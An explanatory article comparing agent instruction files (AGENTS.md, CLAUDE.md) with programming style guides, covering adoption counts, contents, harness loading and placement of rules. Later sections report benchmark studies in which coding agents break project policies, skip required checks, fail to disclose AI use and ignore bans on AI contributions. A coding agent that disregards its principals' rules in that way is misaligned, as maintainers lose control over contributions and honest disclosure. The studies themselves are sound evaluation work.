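# Agent instruction files and style guides as ways of steering AI coding agents

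## What style guides and instruction files are

A style guide is a document in which a project or company sets out how its programmers should write code, including how far to indent, how to name things, and when to add a comment. An instruction file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that gives standing instructions to the AI coding agents working on a team's code. Style guides are decades old, while instruction files became common only in 2025. The two often contain the same rules, but a model takes in and retains text differently from a programmer, and a team has different ways to correct it.

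### Coding agents and the programs around them

A coding agent is an AI model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, assembles its input and runs its commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a login page. The harness adds any standing instructions to the request and sends the whole text to the model. The model might respond with a request to open a file. The harness opens it, adds the contents to the text and sends everything back. This loop continues through edits and test runs until the model reports that the work is finished.

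A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A project's instructions share that space with source code, conversation and the output of every command. A session is one continuous run that begins with a fresh context window. A new session starts without the text of the old one, so anything the agent should still know has to be supplied in writing.

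Several other programs apply fixed rules to code. A formatter rewrites code into a standard layout. A linter reports code that breaks a rule, such as an unused variable. Projects keep their code in a repository, a store of files with a full history of changes, and contributors submit each change as a proposal. Continuous integration (CI) runs automatic checks on every proposal and can block it from merging into the shared code. Harnesses have added hooks, commands that run automatically at set moments regardless of the model's output. A team might use a hook to run its formatter after every edit.

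### What a style guide is for

Style guides are usually justified by their benefit to readers. *PEP 8* (2001), the Python style guide by Guido van Rossum, Barry Warsaw and Alyssa Coghlan, builds on van Rossum's observation that people read code far more often than they write it. A familiar layout lets someone reading an unfamiliar file concentrate on what the code does. The guide's limit of 79 characters per line also helps readers, because short lines let them keep several files open side by side. *PEP 8* puts consistency within a project above consistency with the guide, and consistency within a single function above both. It also tells programmers to break a rule where following it would make the code harder to read, which leaves a good deal to their judgment.

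Under Google's C++ style guide, a rule must bring enough benefit to justify asking every engineer to remember it. That benefit is judged relative to the code people would write without the rule. The guide has no rule against "goto", a jump command with a bad reputation, because hardly anyone at the company uses it.

Other rules are useful almost entirely because they keep code consistent. For example, it matters little where a brace goes, as long as it always goes in the same place. Google reduces many of its consistency rules to "Just pick one and stop worrying about it", reasoning that arguing about them does more harm than flexibility does good. A written rule settles a dispute that would otherwise come back at every review. Google's guidance for code reviewers makes the style guide the final authority on style and treats any point missing from it as personal preference.

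Writing down a rule is not enough to make programmers follow it. They learn much of a style guide by reading and imitating the code around them. In code review, colleagues read a change before accepting it and point out lapses. Formatters set the layout automatically, so programmers don't need to discuss it. Linters catch many violations that follow a fixed pattern, and CI runs such checks on every proposed change, so a contributor who forgot to run them finds out before the merge.

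### From product rule files to AGENTS.md

Instruction files arose because an agent that starts each session afresh needs the same explanations each time. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories. They described the files as a kind of long-term memory because the harness loads them when a session begins, so developers don't have to repeat the rules. The files have no standard length or structure. One of their examples, from a Python library for bioinformatics, has 21 lines; another has 329 lines in 74 sections.

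Early instruction files were each specific to one product. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, used .cursorrules, and GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, used copilot-instructions.md. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) examined the histories of the 100 repositories with the most stars on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, where users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. Of the projects that now have an instruction file, Microsoft's VS Code editor was the first to add one, a Copilot file in November 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, with CLAUDE.md as its instruction file.

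A project whose contributors used different tools then had to maintain several files. In the summer of 2025, Sasha Levin, who co-maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, sent the kernel's developers a list of seven filenames for seven tools, among them CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and .windsurfrules. He proposed making each one a link to the same text (Levin, 2025).

AGENTS.md removed most of that duplication by giving the tools a common filename. According to its website, the format grew out of work by the makers of several agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Amp, Cursor and Factory, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now looks after it. The site's maintainers call it a "README for agents", after the README file that introduces most projects to people. They kept the two files separate so that detailed build steps and conventions would not clutter the README for human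 contributors. The format has no required fields. A short sample on the site has three commands for installing, starting and testing a program, followed by three lines on code style, including one that could appear in a style guide, which specifies single quotes and no semicolons.

Claude Code, the main holdout, began supporting AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026). Projects had already been moving away from CLAUDE.md. It was the first instruction file in 73.7% of popular repositories that adopted one between January and August 2025, but in 17.1% of those that have adopted one since May 2026. Of 2,388 repositories with both files, 1,540 use CLAUDE.md only to point to AGENTS.md.

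### How many projects have one

The size of the trend depends on what one counts. Sharma searched GitHub's public repositories on 27 November 2026, excluding archived projects and forks (copies of other people's repositories), and found 1.4 million AGENTS.md files. Sharma took the starting figure from archived copies of the AGENTS.md website, whose maintainers run the same search and reported "over 20k" files in August 2025. The count rose roughly 70-fold in fifteen months, although the starting figure is a rounded minimum.

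The number of AGENTS.md files overstates the number of projects that use them, because a large repository may have one in each of its subfolders. OpenAI's main repository once had 88. Only 719,000 of the 1.4 million files were at the root, the top level of a repository, where there can be just one. The same search found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories had a CLAUDE.md at the root than an AGENTS.md.

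Counts across all of GitHub include many small and personal projects, but Zarzycki looked only at established ones. The sample was the 22,854 public repositories that, on 16 October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars, a change within the previous 90 days and one of thirteen common programming languages as their main language. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the root. The share was 23.2% in the lowest tier of stars and 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. It also varied by language, from 40.8% of TypeScript projects to 13.0% of C projects. AGENTS.md was more common, appearing in 4,954 repositories, compared with 3,440 for CLAUDE.md.

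The figure of roughly a quarter of active, well-known open-source projects is therefore more useful for judging how common the practice is. However, it measures how many projects have the files, not how many use them. A project can have an AGENTS.md that no contributor's agent ever loads, and people can use agents on a project without one. Neither count includes private company code.

Some projects adopt an instruction file and later remove it. Among the 100 most-starred repositories, Sharma found 47 with some kind of instruction file in September 2026 and 52 two months later. Between the two counts, the developers of Codex, one of the tools behind the format, deleted the root AGENTS.md and all other agent guidance from their own repository.

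### The Linux kernel's two sets of rules

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was among the projects that added an AGENTS.md file between early October and late November 2026. It also has one of the best-known style guides in programming, so it is a rare case where we can compare how one community instructs human programmers and AI agents.

Linus Torvalds started both the Linux kernel and its coding style document, which is still written in his voice. He begins by saying that style is very personal and that he won't force his views on anybody, but that these rules apply to code he has to maintain. Indentation is eight characters wide because its whole purpose is to show where a block begins and ends, which matters most to someone who has been looking at a screen for twenty hours. Wide indentation also pushes deeply nested code to the right, which Torvalds considers a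 useful warning to simplify it. He limits a function to five to ten local variables (named values that exist only inside it) because a human brain can easily keep track of about seven things. Much of his reasoning concerns human eyesight and memory. Because he explains it, programmers who disagree with a rule can see which reason they dispute.

The Linux kernel's rules for agents are in a separate document, *AI Coding Assistants*, written for AI tools and the developers who use them. Agents should follow the standard development process, and the document refers to three existing documents for the details, including the coding style guide. Its new rules concern law and responsibility. Code has to be compatible with the kernel's licence, GPL-2.0-only. The kernel developers also forbid agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's right to submit the code, because only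 a human can legally make that certification.

The kernel's policy also required an "Assisted-by" line disclosing the use of an AI tool, but in October 2026 kernel developers proposed dropping that requirement, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

Instruction files and style guides differ in tone as much as in content. The Linux kernel's README has a passage for language models that opens with "CRITICAL" and includes the instruction that they "MUST read and follow" the document for AI assistants before contributing. The first page of Torvalds's style guide, written for human newcomers, has no such warning and includes a joke about burning a rival style guide.

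Getting from there to an AGENTS.md took more than a year of argument. Levin's *Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (2025) first proposed a central text for agents, with links from each tool's own filename. Another developer answered with a much smaller patch, a three-line AGENTS.md that directed agents to the build file and told them to find and read the existing rules on coding style and submitting patches. This developer wrote that the burden of understanding should fall on the agents. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, disliked having files for particular closed-source products at the top of the kernel's source. He replied to Levin that he had thought the tools were all settling on the README.

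After the README gained a passage for models, the developers disagreed about whether it worked. One suggested adding an AGENTS.md after all, because these tools usually don't read README files. Sasha Levin answered that the assistants he had tried read the README and did the right thing, and offered to revive the AGENTS.md idea if others saw something different. Both remarks rest on informal trials of the tools each person had, and both may well be true, since harnesses differ in which files they load. By October 2026 the concern had returned. *Linux May Get a New Home for AI Agent Skills* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman asked about tools that skipped the kernel's guidance because there was no AGENTS.md, and that Levin replied that a separate patch would deal with it. The repository already contained good rules, but it was unclear whether a harness would give them to the model.

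Rudra discussed another of Levin's proposals, which shows how far guidance for agents can move from style. When kernel developers fix a bug, they add a "Fixes" tag that names the change that introduced it, and maintainers use the tag to work out which versions need the fix. One developer estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the tags are wrong. Levin proposed a written procedure for an agent to trace the bug's history, compare each suspect change with the version before it, and offer no tag when the evidence is insufficient. Style guides seldom contain this kind of procedure, and experienced people mostly learn how to do such investigations from one another.

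### How the two kinds of document differ

A programmer reading a style guide can weigh its reasons, ask a colleague what a rule means, and decide that the rule does not fit a particular case. Most teams write differently for agents. In Zarzycki's census, where AI models did most of the classifying, 74.0% of the directives in instruction files came without a reason, and only 8.3% of the repositories with such files addressed human contributors in them.

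Style guides and instruction files have overlapping but different purposes. A style guide serves the people who will read the code later, so an arbitrary rule is fine if everyone follows it. An instruction file also has to help with the task at hand, so it usually includes commands and facts about the project alongside conventions. The maintainers of the AGENTS.md format suggest including anything one would tell a new teammate. The developers of systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, are stricter. Contributors may add an instruction to systemd's *AGENTS.md* only after they have seen an agent get that point wrong. Google applied much the same test when it left "goto" out of its style guide.

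Human contributors learn a project's norms through review, as Zarzycki points out, whereas an agent often starts its task without that history. After a reviewer corrects a programmer's indentation, the programmer will probably get it right next time, but an agent will repeat the mistake in its next session unless somebody has put the rule where the harness will load it. The rule then takes up part of the context window in every session. In the 2025 mailing-list debate, one kernel developer worried that extra text for agents would fill their limited context and make them perform worse, and added that people too can remember only so much at once. Another replied that the tools would improve and that the time was better spent on documentation for humans.

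Reviewers, linters and CI can check code whether a person or an agent wrote it. A programmer usually wants to stay on good terms with the reviewer and remembers the last rejection, which gives them a reason to follow the style guide before any check. For an agent, Sharma explains, the instruction file is text alongside the task, the code and tool output; the model determines how much weight each gets, and nothing in the agent verifies that it followed the rules. A file proposed for the Linux Test Project, a collection of kernel tests, says that code must follow the kernel's coding style and, directly below, that it must pass the project's automatic style check. Both instructions are only text, so an agent can skip the check as easily as it can get the style wrong. Torvalds's guide also needs outside enforcement, since only a script or a maintainer can keep a patch with four-space indentation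 out of the kernel.

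## Deciding where each rule belongs

AGENTS.md is seldom the best place for all of a team's conventions, because each line takes up context without guaranteeing that agents will follow it. A rule can also go in the style guide, in the settings of a formatter or linter, or in a hook. Some rules don't need to be written down, because the existing code already shows an agent what to do.

### What projects write in their instruction files

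The largest study of what instruction files contain is Zarzycki's census, which treats each repository's root AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set of instructions. The median set has 818 words, the shortest tenth have 163 or fewer, and the longest tenth have at least 3,010. Zarzycki used language models to split the text into 341,852 statements, each a single claim or instruction, and to classify them. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and 17.6% are references, such as commands and pointers to other documents.

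Among repositories with instruction files, 74.4% have at least one rule on code conventions, 72.6% have one on building and delivering the software, and 67.3% have one on how the agent should work. Rules on documentation, testing and version control each appear in roughly 60%. The most common narrower subject is checking the work before declaring it done, which appears in 49.7%.

The topic figures may be unreliable. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' labels. The hand labels matched the models' 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule, but only 43–50% of the time on its topic. The models agreed with one another much more often. With only one human reviewer, we can't tell how often two people would have agreed, but small gaps such as the one between 74.4% and 72.6% mean little.

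In the *Agent READMEs* study, two inspectors labelled 332 of the 2,303 files by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found testing instructions in 75.9% of these files, implementation details (including code style) in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, and build and run commands in 63.0%. Security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. The two studies divide the topics differently and sampled different projects, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but in both, most files cover how to build, test and write the code. The low figure for security doesn't prove neglect because, as Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out, a project may handle security through code review or automatic scanners instead.

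### What is new and what is missing compared with a style guide

Commands are the most obvious addition to an agent instruction file. One web project in the *Agent READMEs* sample lists each test command with its usual running time, about 2 seconds for one and 15 for another, and tells the agent never to cancel them. People reading a style guide have little need for such details.

Rules about the agent's conduct are also new. They appear in 79.3% of the repositories in Zarzycki's census, and some are meant to prevent shortcuts. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 8.1% forbid trivial tests and 4.9% forbid skipping, weakening or deleting tests. Other rules cover whether to credit the AI in commit messages (the notes that accompany each saved change). Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting the AI, while 59 repositories require it.

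Instruction files give no reason for 74.0% of their directives. Most repositories (82.9%) explain at least one directive, but only 10.8% cite an incident or other evidence for any of them. Torvalds, by contrast, explains even the width of an indent. Zarzycki leaves open whether reasons change what agents do, but they help the people who maintain the file. Someone who reads "do not upgrade the date library" with no reason given can't tell whether the problem behind it still exists. A team worried about space can put the reason in an HTML comment, which Claude Code removes before the text reaches the model, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

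Agent instruction files also leave agents less room for judgement than *PEP 8* leaves programmers. Most directives in the census are plain commands, although 53.7% of repositories state an exception to at least one.

Neither study counted code examples, which are common in style guides. Some instruction files also include them. The file for LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, shows a function whose renamed parameter would break other people's code, next to a version that wouldn't break it.

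### The other places a rule can go

An instruction file is one of several ways to configure an agent. In *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and Codex and identified eight mechanisms that a project can store in its repository. In February 2026, they found at least one of these mechanisms in 2,853 established open-source repositories.

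| Mechanism | What it does | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Context files (instruction files) | Add text to every session | 2,586 |
| Settings | Configure the tool for the project | 290 |
| Rules | Give system-level instructions, in Cursor and Codex | 238 |
| Commands | Let a user start a stored prompt with a shortcut | 169 |
| Skills | Supply instructions for a particular kind of task on demand | 158 |
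| Subagents | Define helper agents with their own context windows | 131 |
| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | Connects the agent to outside tools and data | 75 |
| Hooks | Run scripts at set moments | 42 |

Only 42 repositories, about 1.5%, had hooks. The others may still enforce rules through ordinary linters and CI, which the survey didn't cover. But projects that configure the agent itself do so mostly with text. Even skills, which can include scripts, are usually just text. Of the 601 skills that Galster and colleagues found, 514 had no additional files.

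*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) found that few written security rules can be moved into settings. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, used a language model to pick out 870 security-related passages, and compared them with the controls built into Claude Code. About 4–16% had a matching control, depending on how strict the comparison was. To match, a control had to cover the whole rule without also blocking many safe actions. "Never run npm publish" has a match because a permission setting can block that exact command. "Never put customer secrets in logs" doesn't, because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. Nothing in the file shows the developer which of these two rules the harness could enforce.

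Yan counted only controls that need no extra code, and a team willing to write some can enforce more. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures in a personal repository of documents and small scripts, and fixed 38 of them with code and 23 with written rules. The other 57 only needed a correction to a document or record. For example, after an agent used an em dash in a cover letter despite a written ban, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that rejects letters containing one. One person's repository isn't a typical software project, but this record suggests that a maintainer who looks for checks will find quite a few.

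A project's own conventions nearly always need this extra work. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports a test of nine free code-checking tools, with their standard settings, on changes that broke project-specific rules. None of the tools included those rules by default. Leaving a rule to the linter is therefore easy for unused variables, but for a rule about which packages may use which others, someone first has to write or configure the check.

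### Whether agents need a file of their own

The maintainers of AGENTS.md wanted to keep READMEs uncluttered, and they also argue that a separate file gives every tool a predictable place to look. In *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, Kearns (2026) adds that the file should contain what an agent can't reliably work out by itself. Kearns writes for the foundation that looks after the format and so isn't neutral, but the argument is sensible. An agent can find the test folder or identify the programming language, but it can't reliably infer that the obvious build command produces a faulty program. The instruction file for Kubo, a project written in Go, requires "make build" instead of the usual "go build" because only "make build" supplies some settings the program needs.

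Linux kernel developers such as Greg Kroah-Hartman are on the other side, having expected the tools to use the README. PostgresAI, which makes database tools, comes close to sharing one document. Its *AI rules* offers the company's style guide for SQL, the database query language, as instructions for agents, with a button to copy the text. The Kubo example also supports sharing. Kearns concedes that an experienced Go developer could choose the wrong command, so human newcomers need the same warning.

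Much of the dispute is about copying, on which the two sides largely agree. Kearns warns that two sources of guidance can come to contradict each other, and says that an AGENTS.md can point to the documents written for people instead of reproducing them. *Rules*, part of the Cursor editor's documentation, also recommends referring to files because copies go out of date.

Pointers also have a drawback, since the agent has to open the other document before it can follow the rule. Documents written for people may also be long because they include explanations. Most projects would probably do best with a short instruction file that contains the few things an agent needs in nearly every session and points to existing documents for the rest. The Linux kernel's document for AI assistants already works much like this.

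### Whether formatting rules belong in the file

Cursor advises developers to "Use a linter instead" of copying whole style guides into instruction files, arguing that the agent already knows common conventions. Kearns agrees that a rule a formatter can enforce belongs in the formatter's settings. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), dos Santos, Costa and colleagues call putting such rules in instruction files "lint leakage" and list it among six common mistakes. They used a language model to look for it in 100 popular projects. The model flagged 62 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 58.

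Others include formatting and style rules. Anthropic gives "Use 2-space indentation" as an example of a good instruction, though mainly to show that specific wording works better than "Format code properly". *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, by a member of the Cooperative Computing Lab, a university research group, lists "line length 100" among the things that written rules save people from repeating. The developers of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, publish ready-made rules files partly to enforce good code style.

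The evidence that lint leakage is a mistake is weaker than the count suggests. dos Santos and colleagues took the idea from practitioners' articles and did not measure whether agents work better without such rules. They also gave their model only the instruction file, not the project's linter settings, so some of the 58 files may contain rules that no tool checks and that are written nowhere else. In one of their examples, Google's adk-python, the maintainers later moved the style section from AGENTS.md to a skill, so they evidently still wanted agents to have the text.

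Some evidence suggests that a written formatting rule helps. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked at two projects that added a rule requiring four-space indentation, and counted the lines in AI-written commits that broke it. The share of added lines that broke the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0% in a project using Claude Code, and from 20.2% to 7.6% in one using GitHub Copilot. Two hand-picked projects can't establish that the rule caused the drop, since the models or the kind of work may have changed as well. Even if the rule caused all of it, 939 of the 8,516 lines added to the Claude Code project after the change were still indented wrongly, and a formatter would have corrected them in a moment.

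If a formatter can apply a rule, it should, and the instruction file needs at most the command that runs the formatter. If a hook already runs it, the file doesn't need the command either. A project without a formatter is better off with one line on indentation than with nothing. Style rules that no formatter can apply, such as requiring comments to explain something worth knowing, have to stay in prose.

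### A way to sort the rules

Both Kearns and Cursor would keep out rules that make no difference. Kearns's test is whether knowing the instruction would change what the agent does. This favours against-prior rules, which ask for something the model would not do if left alone. Cursor recommends adding a rule only after the agent has made the same mistake repeatedly. Anthropic also suggests waiting for a second mistake, but would include anything a new teammate needs to know. Waiting is sensible for most conventions and reckless for anything that could destroy data. One workable order, which draws on all three, is:

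1. If a single violation could do lasting damage, block the action with a permission setting or a hook.
2. If a formatter or linter already has an option for the rule, switch it on and run the tool in CI.
3. Otherwise, give an agent a few ordinary tasks without the rule. If the results comply anyway, write nothing for the agent.
4. If they don't, put the rule in the instruction file. Use a skill, or a rule tied to certain folders, if it seldom matters. Where a program could decide every case, write a check as well.
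5. If applying the rule takes judgement, explain it in the style guide. The instruction file then needs only a pointer and perhaps the mistake that agents make most often.

Suppose a small team maintains a parcel-tracking service with a web server, a database, and a client library generated from a schema (a formal description of the service's data). The team has eight rules to place.

| Rule | Main place | Text in the instruction file |
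|---|---|---|
| Indent with two spaces | Formatter, which a hook runs after each edit | None |
| Request handlers live in "src/handlers" | Nowhere | None |
| Code in "core" must not import from "web" | Linter, with a custom check | One line giving the rule |
| Never edit files in "client/generated" | Permission setting | The path, and how to regenerate the files |
| Never deploy to production | Hook that inspects commands | One line leaving deployment to people |
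| Run "make test", not "npm test" | Instruction file | The command and the reason |
| Follow six steps to add a new courier company | Skill | None |
| Handle an error only where the code can do something useful about it | Style guide | A pointer, and one common mistake |

Indentation is the easy case, because the formatter corrects it whoever wrote the line.

The rule about handlers, the pieces of code that answer requests, doesn't need to be written down, because all thirty existing handlers are in that folder and an agent adding another will find them there. Anthropic gives almost the same rule as an example of a good instruction, and for some projects it would be. If the team were halfway through moving its handlers out of an old folder, an agent could easily copy the handlers that hadn't been moved yet, and the rule would belong in the instruction file.

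A linter can enforce the import rule, but the team has to set up that check. The team also includes the rule in the instruction file, because otherwise an agent might build a whole change around a forbidden import before the linter rejects it. Gutenberg, the WordPress editor project, has a similar rule in its AGENTS.md that lower layers of the editor must not depend on higher ones.

Blocking edits to the generated files prevents the mistake but leaves the agent stuck, so the instruction file also explains that the agent should change the schema and run the generator. The team has to make sure the setting still lets the generator write to the folder.

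The deployment rule belongs in a hook because one bad release could reach every customer. A permission setting could block the usual command, but a hook script can also check for other commands with the same effect. The script may still miss one, so the team should also make sure the agent can't access the production passwords.

The test command is the best candidate for the instruction file. "npm test" is the usual command in such a project and appears to work, but here it skips the database tests, and nothing in the output would alert an agent to this. It might be even better for the team to change "npm test" to run all the tests, because then neither people nor agents would need the rule.

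Adding a courier company takes six steps and comes up only a few times a year, so the steps go in a skill. Dos Santos and colleagues found a similar procedure in the AGENTS.md of quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines. It covered adding a new operating system, and they judged that it belonged in a skill or a separate document.

The error-handling rule is the hardest to place. No linter can tell whether handling an error is useful, and two good programmers may disagree about a particular case. The style guide can explain the reasons and include a few worked cases from the team's own code. Reviewers have noticed that agents keep returning an empty list when a database query fails, so customers see "no parcels" instead of an error message. That mistake is specific enough to address in the instruction file. For the rest of the rule, the team relies on code review.

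## Getting the rules in front of the agent

Harnesses load instruction files automatically, but the agent has to open a style guide or contributing guide itself. About three quarters of well-known open-source projects have no AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root, so an agent working on them will usually see the rules only if it looks for them.

### Agents with only the documents written for people

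Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a rule that contributors use `assertIs` when a test expects exactly true or exactly false. An agent fixing a bug in Django wrote its test with the looser `assertTrue`. The patch broke the rule but passed the whole test suite, so most benchmarks would have counted it as a success.

The example comes from *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark that counts such violations. It builds on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bugs in 12 Python projects. An AI model split the projects' contributor documentation into 1,759 single obligations. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory, within a contributor's control and possible to check automatically, and had the model write a small program to check each one. Each program first determines whether the obligation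 applies to a run, then whether the agent met it. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so that obligation applies whenever the agent makes a commit.

An agent can't guess many of these policies from general good practice. Only 12 of the 823 resembled a policy in another project, and some conflict. Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one.

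Truong and colleagues asked agents to fix each bug and then prepare a complete contribution, with commits, tests, documentation and a description for reviewers. They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In one condition, they put the web addresses of the project's policy documents in the prompt and told the agent to look at them before starting.

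On average, the agents broke 43.1% of the policies that applied, counting each policy once per run. They fixed the bug in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Even the best combination, DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands, followed 63.8% of applicable policies while fixing 94.4% of the bugs. About half of the violations in successful runs were in how the agent worked, such as committing without running the tests first, and a reviewer who sees only the finished patch would miss them.

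Agents tried to fetch a policy document in 28.9% of runs and obtained some policy text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output or the agent couldn't handle special characters in the page. How often agents tried varied greatly by model. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of its OpenHands runs, and Kimi K2.5 in 3.6%.

In the other condition, the researchers gathered a project's policies into one local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and the compliance rate rose by an average of 8.75 points, to about 66%. They fixed almost as many bugs as before. Most of the improvement was in a few kinds of policy, as the OpenHands results show:

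| Kind of policy | Kept when given web addresses | Kept when given one file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Descriptions and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| General code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests and test style | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation and docstrings | 62.2% | 62.6% |
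| Specialised changes | 72.8% | 69.3% |

The file helped most with commit conventions, which an agent is unlikely to guess. Agents already followed most of the rules on language and framework style, so including them in the file changed little. This supports leaving such rules out of an instruction file unless agents have been breaking them.

The absolute figures are probably too pessimistic. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checking programs and judged 87.2% of them correct. Truong and colleagues also took the rules from each project's latest documentation, while the bugs come from a benchmark published in 2024, so some rules, particularly those on AI, are newer than the code the agents worked on. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable because the same programs checked both. However, the single file also replaced long documents with short separate statements,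 so it is unclear from the study how much the new location helped and how much the new form did.

### Rules about AI contributions

Truong and colleagues told their agents to look for the rules. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested agents without that instruction. They chose 106 issues from 49 open-source repositories that had rules specifically about AI. Each agent had to fix an issue and prepare the contribution. The rules required one of four things: refusing to contribute because the project bans AI-generated work, disclosing the use of AI, running certain checks, or leaving a particular step to a human.

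The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In 347 unaided runs, the relevant rule was not in a file that the harness loads automatically. The agents opened the policy file in 12 of these runs (3.5%). They broke the rule in 248, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file.

Projects often spread these rules over several documents. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, puts the ban and the steps reserved for humans in AGENTS.md, so a harness will load them. It puts the rules on disclosure and checks in the contributing guide and the form for proposing changes, where a human contributor would normally look but an agent may not.

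Yang and colleagues then tried three kinds of help. In the first, they added a one-sentence reminder to AGENTS.md that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy. In the second, they copied the relevant rule into that file word for word. In the third, they waited until the agent had finished and, if it had broken the rule, sent one message naming the rule and asking for a correction. The table gives the range of results across the four agents, counted by run.

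| What the rule requires | Unaided | Reminder in AGENTS.md | Rule copied into AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | No estimate | 0–33% |

The reminder raised disclosure only for the two agents running in Codex. Copying the rule itself into AGENTS.md raised it for every agent except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 going from 37% to 77%. Copying the rule made almost no difference to whether agents ran the checks. GPT-5.5 ran them in 92% of cases with or without the copied rule, and GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever ran them. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that copying the rule improves verification too, but in their results only the correction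 afterwards did.

Without help, no agent refused to contribute. When the ban was in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other three agents never did. The ban conflicted directly with the user's request for a fix. The samples are small, and zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. Even so, maintainers who ban AI contributions shouldn't expect a sentence in AGENTS.md to keep many of them out.

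### How Claude Code loads instruction files

An instruction file avoids the problem of agents not looking, provided the harness actually loads it. Each harness has its own procedure. Suppose the parcel-tracking team from the previous section has a CLAUDE.md at the root of its repository and further ones in its "web" and "core" folders. A developer starts Claude Code at the root. According to Anthropic, the harness then does the following:

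1. It loads the organisation's own CLAUDE.md, if an administrator has installed one on the computer.
2. It adds the developer's personal file, "~/.claude/CLAUDE.md", which applies to all of that person's projects.
3. It adds the CLAUDE.md from the working folder and from every folder above it, starting with the highest.
4. In each of these folders, it also adds CLAUDE.local.md, a file for private notes on the project, after the shared file.
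5. When the agent later reads a file in "web", the harness adds the CLAUDE.md from that folder, and it does the same for "core".

Claude Code combines the files instead of replacing one with another. If the developer had started it in "web", it would have loaded both the root file and the "web" file at launch.

Teams can also divide instructions by subject into separate files in a folder named ".claude/rules". The harness loads each file at launch unless it begins with a list of paths. A rule listing "src/handlers/**", for example, stays out of the context window until the agent reads a file in that folder or its subfolders. This saves space, but an agent that creates a new handler without first opening an existing one may never receive the rule. Path-scoped rules are therefore a poor place for anything the agent needs before it starts.

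An instruction file can also import other documents. If the team writes "@docs/errors.md" in its CLAUDE.md, the harness inserts that document at launch, along with any documents it imports in turn, up to four levels deep. If the team writes "see docs/errors.md" without the @ sign, the agent has to open the document itself.

In SWE-CC, agents opened a local policy file in 91.6% of runs but obtained text from web documents in only 12.6%, so a team should point to files in the repository rather than to a website. Even a local pointer can fail. Kimi K2.5 opened the file in only 42.6% of its mini-SWE-agent runs, even though the instruction was in the task itself. A pointer in the middle of a CLAUDE.md may well do worse. An import guarantees that the agent receives the text, but it uses context in every session.

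Some instructions fail to load for reasons that are easy to overlook. When a shared file imports a document from outside the working folder, such as one in the developer's home directory, Claude Code shows an approval prompt. If the developer declines, the import stays off and the prompt doesn't appear again. If a developer gives the agent access to a second repository, the harness doesn't load that repository's CLAUDE.md by default. Private notes in CLAUDE.local.md normally stay out of version control, so they're missing from any other working copy of the project.

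### AGENTS.md in Claude Code

Before Claude Code began supporting AGENTS.md in September 2026, Anthropic told projects to import that file into a CLAUDE.md. In the announcement, which Sarajčić (2026) reproduces in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, Thariq said that version 2.1.277 would use AGENTS.md in a folder with no CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md files "on their own or alongside CLAUDE.md".

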